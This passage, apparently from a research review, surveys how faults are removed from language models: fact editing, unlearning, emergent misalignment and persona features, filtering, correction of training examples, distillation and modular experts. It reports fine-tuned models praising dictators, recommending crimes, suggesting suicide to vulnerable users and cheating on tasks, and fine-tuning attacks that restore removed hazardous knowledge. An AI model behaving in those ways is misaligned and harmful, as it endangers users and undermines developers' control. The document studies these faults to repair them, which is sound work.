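These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a network can't lose one ability without losing them all. A model that had lost almost all its recitation could still reason and answer questions about a text. But the model also got worse at arithmetic, which shows that different subjects can share structure, so a retain set chosen by subject could miss the overlap. The edit may have only suppressed the memorized text. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed it fully, and they expect that further training could bring some of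 it back.

### How small errors add up

A side effect too small to notice after one edit can matter after thousands. In a network that only multiplies and adds, silencing one answer changes any other answer in proportion to the overlap of their keys. In 4,096 dimensions, two random keys overlap by about 1/64. If each edit silences an answer of size 1, and its side effects are as likely to raise another answer as to lower it, the typical total change after n edits is

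√(n / 4,096)

The combined error is 0.16 after 100 edits, 0.7 after 2,000 and 1.1 after 5,000, by which point it exceeds an answer of size 1. If all the errors were in the same direction, the combined error would reach 1 after 64 edits.

These figures show how edits that each look harmless can together ruin a model. They aren't forecasts, because real keys aren't random and editing methods protect some of what should stay. After 2,000 successive MEMIT edits, for instance, Llama 3 8B did little better than chance at choosing between a true and a false answer about similar subjects. It also preferred the new answer for only about two-thirds of the edited facts, so later edits had probably undone many of the earlier ones.

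AlphaEdit held up better, but Suresh and Hariharan found that it also declined after about 5,000 edits. Protecting existing knowledge therefore delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. Preserving every earlier edit as well leaves fewer free directions for each new one.

Making the edits together can help, because the editor can look for a single change that satisfies all the requests. MEMIT, which changed 10,000 facts in GPT-J at once, did much less damage to similar subjects than ROME did when it made edits one at a time, though the two methods differ in other ways. But a company may have to act on each deletion request as it arrives instead of waiting for a large batch.

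Keeping a model's beliefs consistent takes more edits. If changing one belief properly meant editing 20 related facts, 5,000 edits would cover only 250 beliefs. The limit on successive edits is therefore tighter for anyone who wants a model to hold coherent beliefs, not just give new answers to particular questions.

### Varying entanglement on purpose

Overlap is the usual explanation for this kind of damage, but most experiments compare methods or facts without varying the network's structure. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied that structure and kept everything else as similar as they could. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. For the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps, they used selective gradient masking to confine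 biology to reserved weights. They kept those weights after training because they wanted only to produce models in which biology was separated from other subjects to different degrees.

To check that this had worked, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over each test article and compared the averages for different subjects. By three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models formed a more entangled group and a more separated one. One model in the more separated group had learned biology in the ordinary way for the first 40% of its training, so separation need not begin at the start.

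Wybitul and colleagues then used three unlearning methods on every model, without giving the methods any information about how the models had been trained:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while training on other subjects.
- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values.
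- RMU scrambles the activations for biology and tries to keep those for other subjects unchanged.

They compared the damage when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning that the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The retain cost is the rise in loss on subjects far from biology. None of the methods trained on the neighbouring subjects, which are medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

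| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The baseline is the model trained without any masking. The result for WGA is the most convincing because the two groups of models also separated clearly on the graph of forgetting against damage. RMU caused so little damage to any model that a fourfold difference matters less in practice. The model with 20% masking was also an exception to the RMU trend, because it did about as well as the separated group.

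Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. It may well have changed where the models store biology, because masking is meant to concentrate that knowledge in particular weights. The models may also have differed in how much biology they knew. In the earlier experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a masked model was already poor at biology before the reserved weights were zeroed. Measuring each model's loss from its own starting point accounts for some of this difference, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean the same thing for a model that knew less biology to begin with. Wybitul and colleagues also trained only one model at each level of masking, so the five repeats of each unlearning run can't show how much the results would vary between models trained the same way.

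Even so, the experiment counts directly against the strong holist claim. The models had learned from the same articles and the researchers used the same methods, yet with WGA the same rise in biology loss came with four times as much damage in one model as in others. The damage therefore depends on how a network has organized what it learned, and training can reduce it. A weaker form of holism fits the evidence much better. Unlearning still did some damage in the separated models, and the damage was greatest in the subjects closest to biology, where even a perfect removal would remove some shared knowledge.

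## Can attitudes be removed as memories can?

Researchers can label the texts that teach a model biology and measure what else the model loses when they remove that knowledge. An attitude such as malice is not tied to a set of texts on one subject, because it can show in answers about anything from money to medicine to boredom. The best evidence on whether developers can remove an attitude from a model comes from models that acquired one by accident.

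### Malice learned from insecure code

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but their answers on subjects unrelated to programming also changed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. Harmful answers made up 20% of the replies to eight selected questions and 6% of the replies to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

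In a control experiment that has shaped the debate since, they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the malice, because the two cases differed in the apparent intention of whoever was writing it.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, the model treats its training examples as evidence about the author it is imitating. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is 50 times as likely as a careful one to put a flaw in someone's code. One flawed example raises the probability to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. In a security course, a careful author would include the flaw too, so the probability stays at 1%. When the model's idea of the author does change, its answers change on every subject, because it uses the same idea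 for all of them.

The second explanation is that some of the weights that help a model write insecure code also affect unrelated behaviour, so training changes that behaviour as a side effect.

If the first explanation is right, an editor can target a character that the model could already represent before the fine-tuning. If the second is right, the editor has to target many small changes that may have nothing in common.

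### Ten features that control the behaviour

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not make the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on incorrect answers about any of the subjects did, so the effect is not limited to code. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

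Wang and colleagues got the same result by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

To find it, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

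1. They ran the original and the misaligned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out harmful answers. A sparse autoencoder split each model's activations into 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these features in turn to the activations of the original GPT-4o and counted the misaligned answers, using only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
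4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and checked that subtracting them improved the misaligned models.

The most powerful of the ten responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm or satire, such as joke advice recommending reckless schemes. When the researchers added the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o, it answered like a comic villain. When they subtracted it from misaligned models, those models gave harmful answers less often. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

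So far, this fits the optimistic view, since a broad attitude depended heavily on a direction that researchers could find and subtract. But the attitude had several parts. The toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas one of the satire features made it state more falsehoods. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of faults, which no single feature reproduced.

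Subtraction also worked unevenly. It almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). The summary calls steering a "blunt instrument" because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made the answers incoherent or cut them short.

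### Recovery after about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were still classed as misaligned, all from one ambiguous case, though a table in the study lists full suppression at 200 examples. After a similar amount of training on correct health advice, 0.5% of answers were misaligned. On a wider set of bad behaviours, every score improved, but some had not returned to their original level after about 720 examples.

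This amounts to a relearning test of the model's good conduct. The conduct came back after 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number used in the harmful training, so training on insecure code had probably suppressed it without removing it. A firm conclusion would need a control, such as giving the same 120 examples to a model that had never learned to behave well.

The bad attitude may have survived the training meant to remove it in the same way. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples on the original subject reverse the harmful training, while good examples on another subject mainly suppress its wider effects.

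### Restoring the helpful assistant

The first study focused on features whose activity had risen. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, applied the same method to features whose activity had fallen, adding each of the 1,000 with the largest drops back to the misaligned models one at a time. Many of the features that reduced misalignment respond to advice, explanations or answers to questions, which fits the usual character of a chat assistant.

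The feature that had lost the most activity worked far better than the rest. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other features that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. OpenAI calls this feature the "assistant persona", and it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while subtracting it makes them abstract and whimsical, so permanently strengthening it might also flatten the model's style.

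Many of the features that best repaired misaligned models did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when subtracted. The toxic persona feature, by contrast, can both cause misalignment and repair it. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it.

Either subtracting one feature or adding another can bring a model's behaviour back to normal, so success with one feature doesn't show that the attitude is located there. Researchers who edited facts in models had the same problem when they changed answers by editing layers that causal tracing had not picked out.

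Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar groups of rising and falling features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security made 17 to 35% of these models' answers misaligned. The table shows the effect of adding one suppressed feature back to models trained on the medical advice.

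| Model | Feature added back | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about being an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These are large effects from single directions, and adding random features in the reverse experiment caused almost no misalignment. But the amount of misalignment a feature caused when added did not predict how much it removed when subtracted. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that had caused the most misalignment failed to repair the fine-tuned models. Models trained on bad security advice were the hardest to repair. Harmful fine-tuning had also raised the share of incoherent answers, and neither kind of steering reduced it.

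### Blocking a character during training and afterwards

A more lasting approach than steering is to stop the model from acquiring the attitude. Anthropic tried a version of this in its work on persona vectors (2025), which popularized using trait directions to monitor and control a model's character. The method penalized movement along a trait's direction during training. According to Nadaf, the penalty failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

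Nadaf, an independent researcher, tried a complete block instead of a penalty on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions to block, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference.

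Before the model had any harmful fine-tuning, its directions for different subjects already overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. This supports the first explanation of emergent misalignment, that the character exists before the fine-tuning.

To block the character, Nadaf changed each token's vector h at three layers:

h ← h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The formula subtracts the part of h that lies along them. Nadaf applied the block throughout fine-tuning on bad advice and, in a separate test, to a model that had already finished the same training.

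| Intervention | Timing | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Block the character's directions in the activations | During fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% |
| Block random directions in the activations | During fine-tuning | 27.7% → 27.5% |
| Block the character's directions in the weight updates | During fine-tuning | 26.7% → 26.6% |
| Block the character's directions in the activations | After fine-tuning | About 36% fewer |

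The block in the first row seems to have removed the broad attitude completely, but it also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model's score in Nadaf's experiment for giving bad advice on the trained subject fell from 0.902 to 0. The experiment was meant to test whether a narrow behaviour can survive without the broad attitude, and in this case it did not. A company that needed a model to write flawed code for testing its security tools would want that separation.

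Nadaf read both results from the same alignment score, so they are not independent. Anything that made all the answers more benign would lower both. The block may also have left the model unable to play any bad character, and Nadaf ran no general test of ability on the blocked model. So the experiment doesn't prove that the narrow behaviour and the broad attitude are inseparable. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, cite research by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that training can reach broad misalignment more easily than a fault confined to one subject.

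Blocking the same directions was much less effective after the model had acquired the attitude. Blocking them while it answered removed only about a third of the misalignment, with a margin of error from 17 to 52%. The rest may reach the answers by other routes, or blocking at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

Milder pressure during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the bad character during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the constant push. Ghosal and colleagues described a similar effect when they reserved neurons for memorized text, because the general neurons adjusted to the reserved ones.

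### Three failed edits and one untried

Nadaf also made three edits to the weights of models that were already misaligned, or to the changes that had made them so.

The first test was an attempt to remove a lasting bad disposition without removing the ability to portray a bad author. That ability fell at least as much as the disposition did. This was the least sensitive of the three tests, and it couldn't rule out a modest degree of separation between the two.

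For the second, Nadaf took three published misaligned models, worked out how fine-tuning had changed their weights, and subtracted the part of the change that lay along the character's directions. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.

The third removed the directions from the weights that add to each token's vector. Nadaf then steered the edited model towards the bad character to see how much steering would bring the misalignment back. If the edit had removed the disposition, the model should have needed stronger steering than before, but the same strength was enough. When Nadaf extracted the character's directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. This second check is stronger evidence, because steering inserts a direction from outside and could work even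 in a model that no longer produced it.

These failures are weaker evidence against surgery than their number suggests, because all three edits used the same set of directions. Nadaf found these directions in the activations and applied them directly to the output weights, where they overlapped with the direction of misalignment about as much as expected by chance. The changes made by fine-tuning were about a hundred times more concentrated in another set of eight directions, which Nadaf calls the "write core".

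Nobody has yet edited the write core after training, though it is the obvious next target. Nadaf instead prevented fine-tuning from changing it, with modest results. A measure based on the probability of harmful answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but the share of answers that a judging model rated as misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at portraying a capable villain on request. Editing the same directions after training might have similar side effects.

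### How far the measurements can be trusted

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether these effects are as stable as they seem in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice repaired the model, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of bad advice. The repair seemed to protect the model against the original fault, which would have been a remarkable result.

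The protection depended on the length of the answers. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They claim in their abstract that rapid recovery itself largely disappears under this control, but their results mainly show that the protection disappears. Nadaf adds that the length mismatch came from the good answers Rao and colleagues generated for their repair phase, not from the datasets of the earlier studies.

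If a few dozen examples can restore a model's good conduct and further examples of bad advice can undo it, good conduct after a repair is weak evidence that the attitude is gone. A better test would be to measure whether the second round of training on bad advice changes the model's conduct faster than the first did.

Emergent misalignment also varies widely between models. When Nadaf fine-tuned models on the original code, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. In the first step of training, Nadaf did find the expected contrast, with insecure code pushing the model towards harmful answers slightly more than the educational version did. But ordinary chat data pushed it even more, so much of the change had nothing to do with apparent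 malice. By-products may therefore explain part of the effect, even if a shared character explains the rest.

Training on bad advice misaligned GPT-4o more than training on insecure code did, and it also misaligned all four open models that Vetter and colleagues tested. The phenomenon is therefore real, but results from one model and one dataset are a poor basis for general claims about attitudes.

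### A bad character or blurred characters

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning not only switches a model to a villainous character but also damages the mechanisms it uses to represent different characters and keep them apart. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

Models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 statements from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. They repeated each rating ten times. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The models also answered the same question in the same role less consistently. Across four model families, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

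Much of the instability is therefore a side effect of fine-tuning in general. When the original models played an openly toxic character, they rated care and fairness low, while most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated them high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the misaligned models simply switched to playing a villain.

Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 different characters. In the final layer of the misaligned version, the differences between characters were spread over about 10% fewer effective directions than in the original. The reduction was smaller in the version trained on secure code. Some of the distinctions between characters must have shrunk, because shifting every character equally towards villainy would not change this measure. The researchers trained only one model of each kind for this comparison,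 and the difference was small in most other layers.

A model could both adopt a worse character and become less able to tell characters apart, so the two accounts are compatible, but they call for different repairs. Subtracting the toxic persona might correct the choice of character without restoring the model's ability to tell characters apart. The recovery experiments counted harmful answers, and a model could give few of those while still confusing its characters. None of the four model families showed a detectable loss on 228 MMLU questions, so standard knowledge tests could miss the damage too.

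### Attitudes that form over the whole of training

All these models acquired their malice in a brief round of fine-tuning. Researchers had the original model for comparison, knew what behaviour to look for and could recognize it easily. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this made their case relatively straightforward, and they don't claim that light fine-tuning can correct every kind of misalignment. If an attitude developed throughout training, there would be no earlier version of the model that lacked only that attitude.

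Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in pretraining were harder to remove than birthdays learned in fine-tuning. If attitudes behave the same way, experiments with induced malice make removal look easier than it would be for an attitude learned in pretraining.

However, malice induced by fine-tuning may itself originate in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation, along with sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not make models coherently malicious. At most, 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and by then 32% were incoherent. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, fine-tuning on the result produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% incoherent. One interpretation they offer is that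 fine-tuning connects a character from pretraining with the role of the assistant, rather than creating a new one.

If that is right, the repair with 120 examples broke a recent connection and left the character itself in place. The experiments would then be good evidence about faults that arise when later training attaches the wrong character to the assistant, but much weaker evidence about a value or habit in the assistant's normal character that many stages of training have reinforced.

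Wang and colleagues found a fault closer to this second kind. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to comply with every request sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users unprompted. Nobody had intended this, and Wang and colleagues think it was probably a side effect of that training. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made the behaviour more common. The comparison with the secure code is loose because this data was not a targeted correction, but the result shows that harmless examples don't automatically restore good behaviour.

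For attitudes, removal may also be the wrong goal. A private address does harm if anyone can extract it, so whoever asks for its deletion wants no trace left in the weights. But a model that had lost every representation of cruelty could neither recognize cruelty in a message nor write a convincing villain. Most developers would rather keep the representation and stop it from controlling how the assistant behaves. Users may still be able to activate it, however. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o also becomes active when a user tells the model to play a character without rules.

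## Ways to repair a system whose fault is mixed with what should be kept

Direct edits and ordinary unlearning take few resources, but they often leave the fault in the weights, where further training can bring it back. Developers can also use other repairs, some of which replace far more of the network. The choice depends on what the developer knows about the fault, what else the repair removes, whether the fault can return, and how many resources the repair takes.

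### Returning to an earlier version

Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If a fault appeared in a late stage, they can load a checkpoint from before that stage. They need to know when the fault arose, but not how the network stores it. Because the restored weights predate the fault, they contain no trace of it for later training to uncover.

If a fault stays once it has appeared, a developer can find the last checkpoint without it by binary search. She tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 32 checkpoints, this takes about five tests. The search may still return a faulty checkpoint if the test misses a disposition that appears only with a particular trigger.

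Going back to an earlier version of the model also discards everything useful it has learned since. The loss is small if the fault came from a week of fine-tuning and very large if it came from early pretraining. Some developers store the changes from fine-tuning in a separate set of added weights, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but it removes the good effects of fine-tuning along with the bad.

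A developer can roll back only the copies of a model that it controls. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

### Retraining on filtered data

If a fault dates from pretraining, there may be no earlier version worth returning to. The developer can then train a new model without the texts that taught the fault. O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They used fairly harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for that knowledge.

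Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched the training documents for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove, using about 0.83% as much computing as the training itself. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

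The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biological questions, but about as well on unrelated tests. Some of the original multiple-choice questions were easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options.

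O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

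This is among the best evidence that a repair can last. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined group could go further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, noting that the set of questions and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

A model that lacks certain knowledge in its weights can still use that knowledge when someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A company that keeps its weights private could use this ability by storing sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

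Filtering looks much less promising for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge and may even need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it. This hypothesis fits how hard it is to name the documents that taught a model to flatter.

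### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

The obvious remedy for bad examples in a fine-tuning set is to delete them and train again. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared this with keeping the questions and correcting the answers. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chat examples. As in other experiments on emergent misalignment, the bad advice made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

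Epifano picked a random quarter of the bad examples, 1,712 of them. Some models were trained without these examples. For others, a language model rewrote each answer to be medically correct but similar in length and tone. A second language model then judged the trained models' answers to 56 open questions. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Change to the training set | Misaligned answers |
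|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter of the bad examples | 26.8% |
| Delete them and add human answers about bicycles, pets and similar subjects | 26.3% |
| Delete them and add correct answers to other medical questions | 23.1% |
| Correct the same quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half of the bad examples | 26.3% |
| Correct half of the bad examples | 14.1% |

The drop from deleting a quarter of the bad examples is too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. This may be partly because every model trained for the same number of steps. With 1,712 examples gone, the model went through the remaining ones slightly more than once, so it saw only about 14% fewer bad examples, not 25%. But replacing the deleted examples with human answers on everyday subjects avoided this repetition and still hardly helped, so the content of the replacement matters.

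This could be explained by one account of emergent misalignment, in which the model treats its training examples as evidence about their author. If a quarter of the thousands of reckless answers were removed, the rest would still be overwhelming evidence that the author is reckless, while good answers to similar questions would be evidence against it. Epifano didn't test this explanation, but did find that the rate of misaligned answers did not fall when the rewriter paraphrased a tenth of the bad answers and kept their bad advice.

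Correcting a quarter of the examples also improved the model's medical advice. On 200 questions kept out of training, the model scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than it did after deletion. Correction also worked better than deletion with Google's Gemma 4 12B and with bad financial advice. In models trained to cheat on tasks, deleting a quarter of the cheating examples left the average cheating score unchanged, while replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21 points.

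In a second part of the study, Epifano tried to repair the models already trained on the full bad mixture by giving each another 107 steps of training on 1,712 examples. Training on corrected versions of the bad answers reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. Ordinary chat examples reduced it only to 14.9%. Medical advice also improved, but remained about 10 to 13 points worse than the original model's.

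The same 1,712 corrections were thus far more effective as a final stage of training than as part of the bad mixture. Repair may therefore take little extra training, but it may not remove everything the model had already learned from all 6,849 bad examples. Epifano didn't test whether the repair survives further training, and cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which similar repairs left misalignment that could still be triggered by prompts resembling the original training.

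Correction requires less exact knowledge of the fault than deletion does, since good answers to other questions in the same field worked almost as well. Finding the bad examples can still be hard. Epifano first used gradients to estimate how much each example had contributed to the misaligned answers. On the ten groups of examples used to develop the best method, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect of deleting each group, but on 20 new groups the correlation was −0.05. Epifano found better examples to correct by having a language model read the answers and rate how harmful they were, which cost a few dollars.

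Standard tests would not have shown either the damage or the repair. Accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests stayed within one point of the original model's, while the judged quality of written advice varied by more than 50 points. To find out what a repair has made worse, a developer has to examine the kind of answers that users receive.

### Steering while the system runs

Steering is the quickest way to change a model's behavior once someone has found a direction for the trait. It adds little computation to each reply, and the developer can adjust its strength or turn it off. But it can make answers less coherent, as it did in the experiments with persona features.

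In Epifano's study, steering the faulty model by subtracting a direction for reckless advice from its activations lowered its recklessness score by 9.2 points out of 100. But the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights was almost at right angles to that direction, so steering partly counteracted the fault's effects without reversing that change. Steering is a reasonable temporary measure for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

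### Training a fresh network on a suppressed one

A developer can also use the faulty model as a teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first suppressed a model's unwanted ability and then used distillation, training a second network with random starting weights to imitate it. For each piece of text, the training program compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to every possible next token. It minimizes

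Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero when the two networks agree completely.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. The English-only model was a perfect teacher because it had never learned the unwanted material, Korean. They then trained two students to imitate it, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

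Both students came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that had started as the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the fresh student learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The first student's Korean ability had survived in its weights even though its outputs closely matched those of a model that never had it.

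Perfect teachers are rarely available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning. They also tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Fresh students consistently relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the teacher had separated the unwanted ability from those it was meant to keep. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher only 62% accurate on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for another method, and the RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less.

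This repair replaces every weight, yet the student keeps most of the behaviour. So even if a deep fault can be cured only by replacing the network, the behaviour worth keeping may survive, provided the new network can learn it from the old one.

The price is close to that of training from scratch. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues tried scrambling the suppressed model only partly before retraining it. The new starting weights are

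θ_new = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old network to erase. If a weight is 2, the noise is 1, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 2 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.86. With both α and β at 1, nothing of the old weights remains. The researchers then trained the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one, usually until the copy had recovered at least 95% of the original performance on the material to be kept.

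More scrambling made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but required more training. At the strongest setting, the ability was as hard to relearn as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the procedure used 60 to 80% as much computing as that retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the imitation stage uses unlabelled text.

Those figures come from small models with clearly separate abilities. On Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by about 5%. Several other methods had a similar tradeoff on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too little, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

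The experiments covered languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge. When distillation is used to remove an attitude, the student model also imitates any bad conduct that the teacher still shows. The student may lose useful skills too, if the text used for imitation doesn't require the teacher to use them.

### Experts that can be left out

These repairs would be easier if developers had kept different kinds of training apart. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds a language model from experts that separate organizations can train on their own data. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks and trains the copy beside the original for 50 billion tokens, while the original blocks and the attention heads stay frozen.

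Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with one another. Each expert has its own row in the router. The developer assembles the full model by putting the experts side by side and stacking their rows. The developer can withdraw one owner's data by removing that owner's expert and its row. Nothing else needs repair, because no other expert has trained on that data.

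The final model had 37 billion parameters and eight experts, one for public text and one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed.

An expert can still reveal its training data while it is part of the model. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents, generated ten continuations per document, and checked whether any closely matched the original text. The model with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on them.

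Separation also lowers performance somewhat. A smaller version with four experts had an average test score of 47.8, while a model trained jointly on all the same data scored 51.5 with about twice the computing. Joint training with equal computing and half the data scored 46.3, so the separated design did better for the same amount of computing.

REX moves hazardous knowledge into new experts after ordinary training, when separating it is much harder. In one model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of random experts had almost no effect, so REX had moved some of the knowledge. But most of the drop came afterwards, when Jin and colleagues used RMU to lower the score to 29.6%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the score rose to 55.0%.

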